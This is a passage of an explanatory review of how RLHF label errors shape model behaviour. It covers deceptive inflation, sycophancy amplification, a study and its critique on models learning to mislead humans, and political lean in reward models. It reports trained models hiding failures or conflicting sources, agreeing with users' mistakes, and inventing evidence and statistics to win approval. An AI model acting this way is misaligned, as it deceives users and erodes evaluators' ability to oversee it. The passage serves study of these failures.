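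A choice between two answers also leaves out how much the difference matters to the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The minority who need a grant would benefit greatly from the information, but their labels count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone how much users value an answer on average, even with unlimited data.

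For a factual claim, average value would be a doubtful target anyway, since people's satisfaction with an answer about X is not evidence for X. A developer may do better to detect the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. They tried it on Anthropic's dataset, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers' text explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. A similar drop might alert a developer to the dispute about X. The method would help less with the story about the storm if nearly everyone believed it, because there would be little disagreement to detect.

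Asking annotators to explain their choices is another way to look for hidden context, but their explanations may be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of replies. For four of each person's choices, Wu then presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. The participants missed 91% of these switches. One participant had chosen a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by connecting the name with Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

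### Answers that look good

In the worked examples, the annotators' error rates are assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from what annotators can see and derives which behaviour RLHF then rewards.

Their model distinguishes the full situation $s$ from the annotator's view of it, $o(s)$. For a factual answer, the situation could include the documents that the policy found in a search, while the annotator sees only the finished text. From this view the annotator forms a belief $B$ about which situations are likely. If $G(s)$ is the real value of a situation, its apparent value is

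$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

An answer's apparent value is the average value of all the situations that the annotator considers possible, weighted by how likely they seem. Annotators choose between answers by the usual logistic formula, but using apparent values instead of real ones. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if annotators had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average real value, $J$.

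Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the annotator's estimate. The overestimation error $E^+$ is how much better a situation looks than it is, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is how much worse it looks. They compare the policy that RLHF favours with the one that is really best.

- **Deceptive inflation** occurs when the favoured policy causes more overestimation on average than the best policy, and also has a higher average apparent value.
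- **Overjustification** occurs when the favoured policy causes less underestimation on average than the best policy, but has a lower average real value. It corrects an unfairly low impression at a cost that isn't worth paying.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, explains deceptive inflation and overjustification with the example of a child who has to clean the house, in Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. If the child wants to play instead, they can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is when a child who really is cleaning keeps carrying the broom past parents who are watching television.

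The paper's central theorem says that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't really best, and the policy that is really best doesn't look best, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

where the bars denote averages. The favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy and a lower $J$, so the difference $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$ must be larger. Either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.

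The theorem requires that the same situation always looks the same to the annotator and that training fully optimises apparent value. It holds even if the annotator's beliefs are unreasonable, but it does not show how large the loss is.

Readers may take "deceptive" to mean more than the definition does. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately avoided any claim about a system's internal reasoning, since a policy can arrive at misleading behaviour by trial and error. Filan pointed out that a policy can count as deceptive under this definition merely because the best policy would happen to inform people better. He also suggested that someone worried about an AI system's mistakes might welcome overjustification, because it keeps people informed.

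### The source left out

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software while an annotator reads its log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failed installation. If the annotator isn't suspicious enough, RLHF rewards the agent for hiding failures.

A factual answer can have the same structure. Suppose a policy searches for documents before answering a question about the telegraph cable, and the annotator sees only the answer. Sometimes the documents agree, and a plain answer is worth 10 points. Sometimes a credible document contradicts the answer. The answer is then worth 5 points if it mentions the conflict and nothing if it hides it. An annotator who reads an answer with no mention of a conflict suspects with probability $h$ that the policy has hidden one. The plain answer therefore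 looks worth

$$10(1-h) + 0\cdot h = 10-10h$$

When the documents agree, the policy can also attach a long record of its search, which proves there was no conflict but wastes the reader's time. This reduces the answer's real value to 7 points, which is also its apparent value.

| Suspicion $h$ | Apparent value of a plain answer | If the documents conflict, RLHF rewards | If they agree, RLHF rewards |
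|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | Hiding the conflict | The plain answer |
| 0.4 | 6 | Hiding the conflict | The long record |
| 0.8 | 2 | Mentioning the conflict | The long record |

Training on a trusting annotator's labels produces deceptive inflation, training on a suspicious annotator's labels produces overjustification, and training on labels from an annotator in between produces both. The policy hides conflicts whenever $h$ is below 0.5. More generally, if the penalty is 5 points for mentioning a conflict and a further $r$ for hiding it, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$. Lang and colleagues derived the same threshold for their installation example, and simulations with a synthetic annotator matched it exactly.

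In this example, the annotator's suspicion stays fixed while the policy changes, but real annotators might become more suspicious after catching a few hidden conflicts. Lang and colleagues show that average apparent value equals average real value if an annotator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. An annotator who never sees the documents is unlikely to learn that much about the policy.

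The model also covers only a narrow kind of harm. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this from harm that occurs when people fail to predict an answer's later effects. For example, an annotator could see everything the policy saw about lisinopril and still not foresee that a confusing sentence would lead a patient to take a double dose.

### Correcting for what annotators believe

A developer who knew how annotators interpret what they see could try to infer their values from their choices. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates the idea with an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's position it seemed to be holding it. If the developer knows the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball,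 their approval is good evidence that they value grasping, and the developer can credit it to grasping rather than to placing the hand in front of the ball.

This doesn't always work. In the example of the hidden conflict, suppose the developer knows that $h$ is 0.2. The labels indicate that a plain answer looks worth 8 points, a mixture of two unknown values:

$$0.8\,C + 0.2\,H = 8$$

Here $C$ is the value of a plain answer when the documents agree, and $H$ is its value when it hides a conflict between them. The real values are $C = 10$ and $H = 0$, but $C = 7$ and $H = 12$ fit equally well. A developer who chose the second pair would reward hiding conflicts, despite knowing exactly how annotators interpret the answers.

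Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity, and write it as $\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\mathbf\Gamma$. The matrix $\mathbf B$ contains the annotator's beliefs, and $\mathbf\Gamma$ adds up step rewards into a total value. A change in total values belongs to the ambiguity if some set of step rewards could produce it and it averages to zero, under the annotator's beliefs, for every possible view. If only a change of zero meets both conditions, the labels determine the values up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of data can determine them without further assumptions.

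More comparisons can remove the ambiguity. Annotators could judge some answers with the documents open, which would show $C$ and $H$ separately. Or the developer might find, on subjects the annotators know well, that a long search record lowers an answer's score by 3 points. Since an answer with the record is worth 7, $C$ must be 10 and $H$ must be 0.

Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. But the error can still be large enough to matter. If $C$ is known to be 10 and the developer assumes that $h$ is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the inferred value of hiding a conflict is 2 instead of 0. If they assume 0.1, the inferred value is −10.

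The researchers tested the correction in four versions of their software examples. Standard RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three. The researchers attributed the corrected method's one failure to ambiguity. They attributed one of its successes to luck, because ambiguity remained there too. They also constructed a case in which some values consistent with the labels lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. The problems were very small and the researchers specified the beliefs of the simulated annotators, so the results show only that the correction can work in principle.

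Annotators don't assign probabilities to every possible situation, so Lang and Forré describe their beliefs in terms of features. For a factual answer, these might be "confident" and "true". If annotators believe that every confident answer is true and every hedged one false, we can't tell from their labels how much they value each feature separately. When some of the items are summaries with the source text attached, annotators can recognise a confident falsehood or a hedged truth, and we can separate the two values. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete if annotators' beliefs, taken together, cover the feature combinations that can really occur.

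They also relax the requirement to know the exact beliefs. A more flexible model of those beliefs is enough if it is complete and can represent everything the true model can. They suggest building such models from existing large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they do not test it with an experiment.

A simpler alternative is to estimate which labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the probability that an annotator's choice is reversed, using features such as answer length and the language model's confidence in the ranking. This is more realistic than assuming the same error rate for every label. But if most annotators prefer a confident falsehood, the ranking learned from their labels will too, and the method may treat the minority who chose the true answer as mistaken.

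Two groups of annotators who disagree about a factual claim may both want true answers and differ only in what they believe. A developer who modelled both sets of beliefs correctly could infer that both groups value truth, but would still need evidence about the claim from outside the labels to reward the right answer.

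## How training enlarges a labelling bias

In the telegraph cable example, 64% of annotators preferred the false story about the storm. A policy trained on their labels may tell that story far more than 64% of the time, even if it rarely told it before training. This can happen without the labels getting any worse, because training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

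### From a small lead to near certainty

Suppose the starting model gives the false answer 5% of the time and the true one 95% of the time. The reward model scores the false answer 0.575 higher (the gap rounded to 0.58 in earlier examples), and the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by

$$e^{0.575/0.1} = e^{5.75} \approx 314$$

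Training raises the odds of the false answer from about 0.053 (5 to 95) to about 16.5, so the updated policy gives that answer about 94% of the time.

Dividing the gap by 0.1 is equivalent to raising the annotators' 64:36 odds to the tenth power. The penalty doesn't prevent this change, because the change raises the average reward by about 0.51 and incurs a penalty of only about 0.26. The table shows how often the updated policy gives the false answer under other annotator preferences and penalties, again starting from 5%.

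| Annotators who prefer the false answer | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 52% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 13% | 28% |
| 64% | 8.6% | 48% | 94% |

When most annotators choose the true answer, as in the top row, a weak penalty almost eliminates the false one. But developers normally set one penalty for all questions, so weakening it increases the effect of bad labels as well as good ones.

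A real policy can also give more than two answers. Suppose the starting model gives a confident true answer 1% of the time, a hedged true answer 94% of the time and the false answer still 5% of the time. If the confident true answer scores 0.41 above the false one, the gap found earlier for two equally confident answers, the updated policy gives the confident true answer about 92% of the time and the false one about 8%. The same bias therefore does much less harm when the policy can state the truth confidently, which it can't do reliably if it hasn't learned the fact.

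The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for each question separately. In practice, developers stop training before that point, and one network handles every question, so the policy may learn a general habit of sounding sure rather than a particular story about a storm. The penalty of 0.1 is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards.

### Which way behaviour drifts

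*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, gives a general rule for which behaviours training increases. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour, such as repeating a falsehood, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w=e^{r/\beta}$ be the weight that training gives to an answer with reward $r$. (The paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty used here.) For a given prompt, the change in how often the policy shows the behaviour is

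$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance and the average on the right are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than the rest. In the two-answer case, the covariance is about 14.9 and the average weight is about 16.7, which gives a rise of 89 percentage points, from 5% to 94%.

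For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

$$p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)$$

where $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average weight of answers that show it, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. If $p$ is close to zero, there is little for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely protected. How rare the behaviour must be depends on the reward gap, however. With a gap of 0.575 and a penalty of 0.1, a starting rate of 5% gives almost no protection, while a falsehood that begins at one answer in 10,000 rises to only about 3%.

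When the penalty is strong, the direction of the drift depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap. With a weaker penalty, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets 1 point, while nine in ten corrections get 0 and the tenth gets 3, so that corrections average 0.3 points. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with a penalty of 2 raises agreement to 55%, but training with a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 15%.

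The paper also traces the mean reward gap back to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model fits annotators' choices exactly, the gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can favour one kind of answer even when annotators choose the other more often. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10%, perhaps because they are grovelling, win only 1% of the time. Annotators choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but agreeing answers receive a slightly lower reward on average. A developer who only counts how often agreement wins could therefore predict the wrong direction of change, even under a strong penalty.

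### Agreeing with a user's mistake

The paper applies this rule to sycophancy, which it defines as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The original question about the cable contains no such belief, so a policy that invents the storm makes an ordinary factual error. If the user writes "I think a storm broke it in 1860", the same answer is sycophantic.

The covariance formula applies to both cases, but annotators can have different reasons for choosing the false answer. An annotator who cannot check the claim about the cable may judge it by its confident tone. When the user holds a mistaken belief, even an annotator who knows the truth may prefer an answer that agrees, because it seems kinder or saves the user embarrassment. Giving that annotator a search engine would not change the label. Annotators who like agreement may also reward asserting a contested claim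 to one user and denying it to another, so the bias doesn't favour either side of a dispute.

Annotators may also share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect this is most likely when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. They predict that separating the two jobs would reduce sycophancy, but they didn't test this. Anthropic's 2022 annotators and the Search Arena voters, discussed earlier, both judged replies to their own messages.

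To stop training from increasing sycophancy, the researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. If one answer in the first example agreed with the user and the other corrected them, the penalty would be $0.1\times\ln 314$, or 0.575, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps the false answer at 5%. The researchers prove that this method produces the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that agree with the user no more often than the starting model. It does not make the policy less sycophantic than the starting model.

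The method needs a detector that recognises agreement, which can be difficult when a user only hints at an opinion. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors. Even with a perfect detector, someone would have to decide whether the user's belief is false, because the penalty applies only when it is. If no one on the project can check a claim, the developer doesn't know whether to apply the penalty. The researchers did not test their version, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

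They tested how often three publicly available reward models favour agreement. The prompts were factual questions where the user had either added a tentative suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, then scored them with the reward models. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Results were similar across the three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

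The researchers then used best-of-N selection, which samples several answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. A model further trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

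The selection result follows partly from the method, because the same reward model was used to sort the prompts and then choose the answers, although a different language model generated the answers. The scores may also reflect style, because a model told to support the user probably writes more warmly, and the study did not control for tone or length. One example prompt asks for a favourite colour, which a user can hardly get wrong. The 30 to 40% figure is therefore a rough estimate for these prompts, and it also means that the reward models scored correction higher on most of them.

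### Do trained models fool people more often?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Annotators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and annotators had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

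The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgements. The annotators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers checked these judgements against the reading dataset's answers, which several people had agreed on without a time limit, and against a full set of tests for each program.

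For the reading task, the researchers trained policies with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, instead of using a learned reward model. They based this rule on a pilot in which annotators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

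| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Annotators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that annotators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but the share of wrong answers that annotators approved rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these shares only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not simply come from the model getting different questions wrong.

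Before the model was trained, annotators were wrong about 41 to 43% of the time on the reading task, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. For these annotators, the correct answer was close to unverifiable in three minutes, even with the passage in front of them.

The annotators seemed to try just as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of annotators, depending on the experiment. The trained reading models invented more plausible evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. One annotator agreed with a model because of statistics it had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to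 read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the annotators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe what they call major bugs in this experiment. When they reran the general reading experiment, their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

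The code shortened the passages before giving them to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions. It classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the passage. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer and the reward models could not check it against the text, training could improve little except the argument.

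The critics then gave both models the full passages. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could read longer texts, and made the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the problems with missing passages but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement.

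They corrected only this experiment and did not rerun the human study, the reading experiment with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment. They found that the programming experiment's code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length. The length limit could have encouraged the dense code that annotators found hard to read.

The critics also define reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while true accuracy falls. They report that this did not happen even when they put the missing-passage problems back. But their definition excludes Wen and colleagues' main finding, that people approved more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. Only a new human study could show whether the corrected policy's arguments mislead people.

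Such a study might find that the policy is wrong less often but more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose its error rate falls from 51% to 28%, as the corrected run implies, while the share of wrong answers that people approve rises from 47% to 70%, as in the original study. Wrong answers that people approve would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers. Users would be better off overall, but would have more trouble spotting the remaining mistakes.

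According to the critics, Wen and colleagues say they limited the information by design, because real annotators often can't read everything relevant. In a published response, Wen and colleagues added that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long passages. They maintain that the effect was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

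The defence is reasonable for the reward model, since some real annotators judge claims without seeing the evidence. It is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the policy the text it needs to answer. The original paper also presented the experiment as standard RLHF and did not mention that the passages were missing, so readers could not have known how little chance the policy had of being right.

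The human measurements are still valid for these particular models. Annotators approved more wrong answers after training, in a setting where the reward depended on persuasive arguments and the policy usually lacked the evidence. This is relevant to unverifiable claims but is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result has held up better so far, mainly because nobody has rerun it. Its reward was based on two easy tests rather than preference labels. Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how strongly standard training acts on the incentive to mislead people, though they do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates that incentive.

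### Why random swaps are a mild test

Reward models can seem more robust to bad labels than they are. In the experiments described earlier, Wu had to swap between a sixth and a third of the labels at random before the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved. Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Choosing from more answers helped less as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. But the damaged reward models still gave their chosen answers higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

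Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. If the original annotators preferred confident falsehoods, this reward model would score them higher too, and choosing them would count as success. The experiment therefore measures the damage from additional random error, but not from errors the annotators already shared.

Wu's study of secretly swapped choices, in which 91% of the swaps went unreported, has a similar limit. Participants had no side-by-side view to remind them which reply they had chosen. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the reply was not their choice, so criticising the reply was not enough. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected at the time described them afterwards. The study suggests that asking annotators to review their own labels would catch few recording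 mistakes, but it did not measure how often their original choices were wrong.

Using language models as judges may bring back the agreement bias. When Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly named a model's choice, said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

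Real labelling errors are unlikely to be as evenly spread as Wu's random swaps. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency leaned systematically in a particular direction. Suppose that 55 of 100 labels favour a true answer and the starting model gives that answer half the time. Training with a penalty of 0.1 raises this to 88%. If a software fault swaps 16% of the labels at random, about 53 still favour the truth, and the trained policy gives the true answer about 80% of the time. If the same confidently worded falsehood instead misleads 16 annotators who would have chosen the true answer, only 39 labels favour the truth, and the trained policy gives the true answer about 1% of the time.

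In both cases, 16 of every 100 labels change. Testing the reward model on held-out labels would not reveal the shared error, because the same kind of annotators produced those labels too.

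## Truthfulness and neutrality on contested questions

Suppose 62% of annotators prefer an answer that asserts a contested claim. A developer can't tell from the labels which answer the model should learn to give, even knowing which groups the annotators belong to. That choice depends on the facts and on how a model should behave when people dispute them.

Two annotators who are both certain that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election may still prefer different answers to the question of who won. One answer is that Biden won. Another is that officials certified his victory, though many Americans believe he won by fraud. Both are true. An annotator who wants models to give the best-supported answer will probably prefer the first, while one who wants them to acknowledge public disputes will prefer the second. If the guidelines don't specify which behaviour the developer wants, the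 labels mix disagreement about the election with disagreement about what makes a good answer.

### Four answering policies

A model could follow the best evidence, which on technical questions usually means the consensus of specialists. It could also report the dispute without taking a side, abstain, or state a probability. The table shows what each policy might produce for four questions. The question about the invented depot explosion is asked on the first evening.

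| | Who won the 2020 election? | Where did COVID-19 come from? | What caused the depot explosion? | Who owns the Falkland Islands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | Biden | Probably animals, but nobody has proved it | Nobody knows yet | Evidence alone can't settle this |
| Report the dispute | Officials certified Biden, but many Americans reject the result | The WHO's advisers favour animals, and some US agencies favour a laboratory leak | Each government blames the other | Britain administers them and Argentina claims them |
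| Abstain | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| State a probability | Biden, over 99% | Animals, 80% (an invented figure) | No basis for a figure | A figure has no clear meaning |

An answer based on the evidence doesn't depend on how many people believe it. If a campaign persuades millions more people that the election was stolen, the certified count stays the same and so does the answer. Using a different pool of annotators doesn't change it either. The strongest objection to this approach is that somebody has to choose which specialists to trust, and a mistaken choice affects every user of the model. On the origin of COVID-19, a developer who trusted virologists and one who trusted certain intelligence agencies could train models that lean in opposite directions.

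An answer that follows the WHO's advisers must also include their doubt about an animal origin. On the first evening after the depot explosion, there is little information for applying the policy, and the policy can't settle who owns the Falklands.

A report of a dispute can be accurate whichever side is right, and annotators can judge it more easily. In van der Velden and colleagues' experiment, people's politics made almost no difference to whether they recognised a clearly stated position, so annotators who disagree about the Falklands should still agree that Argentina claims them. Reporting the dispute is probably the best of the four policies for the Falklands.

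Reporting both sides works badly for the 2020 election because it risks false balance. Anyone who persuades enough people to doubt the result can get that doubt mentioned in every answer. A developer can limit the damage by having the model add that courts and election officials found no fraud large enough to change the result. But annotators who believe the election was stolen will object to that sentence, so the labels will again depend on annotators' politics.

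A model that declines to answer can't spread a falsehood, and the user loses little by this if nobody has good evidence, but much more if good evidence exists. If a model abstained on every disputed fact, people could remove a fact from its answers by disputing it. Preference labels would also penalize abstention, since refusals lowered scores more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study. "Nobody knows yet" is a claim about the evidence rather than an abstention, and in the depot example it later became false.

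Giving a probability preserves information that the other policies can lose. Putting Biden's victory at over 99% and an animal origin for COVID-19 at 80% shows that the evidence for the first disputed claim is much stronger. A developer can also check such figures over many questions, because about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated model puts at 80% turn out to be true. But nobody can check the figure for a question that is never settled, and the origin of COVID-19 may be one. A probability about the Falklands would have to refer to a definite event, such as a ruling by a particular court.

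Annotators' choices can't supply the probability that a contested claim is true, because the share who prefer an assertion doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. Comparisons can even push a model away from the right figure. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% probability that a virus came from animals, while 60% of annotators are sure it did and 40% are sure it came from a laboratory. The larger group prefers an answer of 99% to one of 80%, and 80% to 55%, so the reward model scores 99% highest.

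A sensible developer would probably mix the policies. The model would state the election result plainly, give the better-supported origin of the virus with its uncertainty, say what investigators don't yet know about the depot, and describe both claims to the Falklands. But someone would first have to sort the questions into these categories. People who believe the 2020 election was stolen would class its result as an open question, so they would dispute the sorting as well as the result.

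### Reward models that learned only from facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training reward models to favour truth also avoids political bias. There is no obvious reason why such training would favour a party. They trained reward models on true and false statements, then measured how the models scored political ones.

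The political test set, TwinViews-13k, contains 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them and was instructed to keep each pair similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and a more sustainable future. The right-leaning one is that government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model counts as left-leaning if it gives the left-leaning statements a higher average score than the right-leaning ones.

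The researchers began with three publicly available reward models, which they describe as trained only on standard human preference datasets. All three leaned left, and the larger models leaned further left. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also differed in training data and method.

They then trained their own reward models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, at sizes of 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. These reward models learned nothing from annotators' preferences. Each learned to score correct statements above incorrect ones, using one of four datasets:

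- TruthfulQA, a varied set of questions that its designers wrote to draw false answers from language models
- FEVER, which is based on facts from Wikipedia about people, places and other subjects
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini generated for the study

The researchers trained models of three sizes on four datasets, repeating each of the 12 combinations five times with different splits of the data. In 11 of the 12, left-leaning statements received a higher average reward than right-leaning ones. The lean usually grew with model size, and the comparison between sizes is fairer here because models of every size learned from the same data.

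A regression then estimated the effect of a statement's political leaning on its score for each topic. Each figure below is the sum of the general effect of leaning and the extra effect for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns come from models with different reward scales, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared between columns.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
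|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On taxation, both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher than left-leaning ones. For the existing models, the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

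### Where the lean could come from

Fulay and colleagues searched the training data for political material using keywords and checked the matches by hand. They found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of each other dataset. They removed these examples before training, so openly political content probably can't explain the result. But deciding what counts as political is hard. One of the few removed examples with a possible leaning asked what is mainly to blame for recent global warming and gave "human actions" as the answer. This is a scientific finding, but it has become partisan in the United States.

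Wording might also explain the political lean. If false statements in the training data contained more words such as "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could learn to score both lower. To test this, the researchers trained a much simpler model that used only sequences of up to three words. Its lean resembled that of the full reward models only on the statements by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may well explain the lean there. The other three datasets showed no clear relationship. Simple word patterns are therefore unlikely to be a general cause, but a large model could still be detecting subtler differences in tone that short phrases don't capture.

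The political statements may also have been uneven. The researchers used Gemma, a small language model, to classify them. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but right-leaning statements only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 seems to have written some conservative positions in a liberal style. If reward models score that style higher, this would reduce the measured left lean rather than create it.

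A more provocative explanation is that true claims are unevenly spread across party positions. Let $b$ be the extra reward for a true statement, $t_L$ and $t_R$ the shares of left- and right-leaning statements that are true, and $s$ any direct preference for the left. The average lead of left-leaning statements is then

$$b\,(t_L-t_R)+s$$

If $b$ is 1 and the shares are 60% and 50%, a reward model with no political preference would still score left-leaning statements 0.1 higher. Fulay and colleagues measured only the total, so they can't rule out this explanation. Testing on a set with the same number of true statements on each side could rule it out. TwinViews isn't suitable for this test because many of its statements are about what governments should do, which people can't settle by checking facts.

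The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. If the models trained on facts were only rewarding established findings, their lean should be among the strongest on climate change, because scientists broadly agree about its cause. But their lean on climate change was less than a third of their lean on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

Fulay and colleagues also suggest that models may learn during pretraining which issues are politicised. A model might associate the style of reliable sources with one side's positions, and training it to reward truth could strengthen that association. Larger models may learn such associations better, which would explain why they leaned further. But they may also be better at recognising true claims, so the effect of size doesn't show whether these associations cause the lean.

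A developer who finds a political lean in a reward model can't assume that partisan annotators caused it, since a similar lean appeared in models trained without preference labels. Replacing preference labels with a dataset of facts might not remove the lean. The researchers did not train policies with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of the lean would carry over to a chatbot's answers.

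### What developers ask for

OpenAI (2025) combines the answering policies in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. On factual questions, it wants models to use reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On moral questions, they should usually give context without taking a stance, though they should plainly condemn genocide and slavery. When a topic has several significant perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each and divide attention in proportion to each perspective's "level of acceptance and evidential support".

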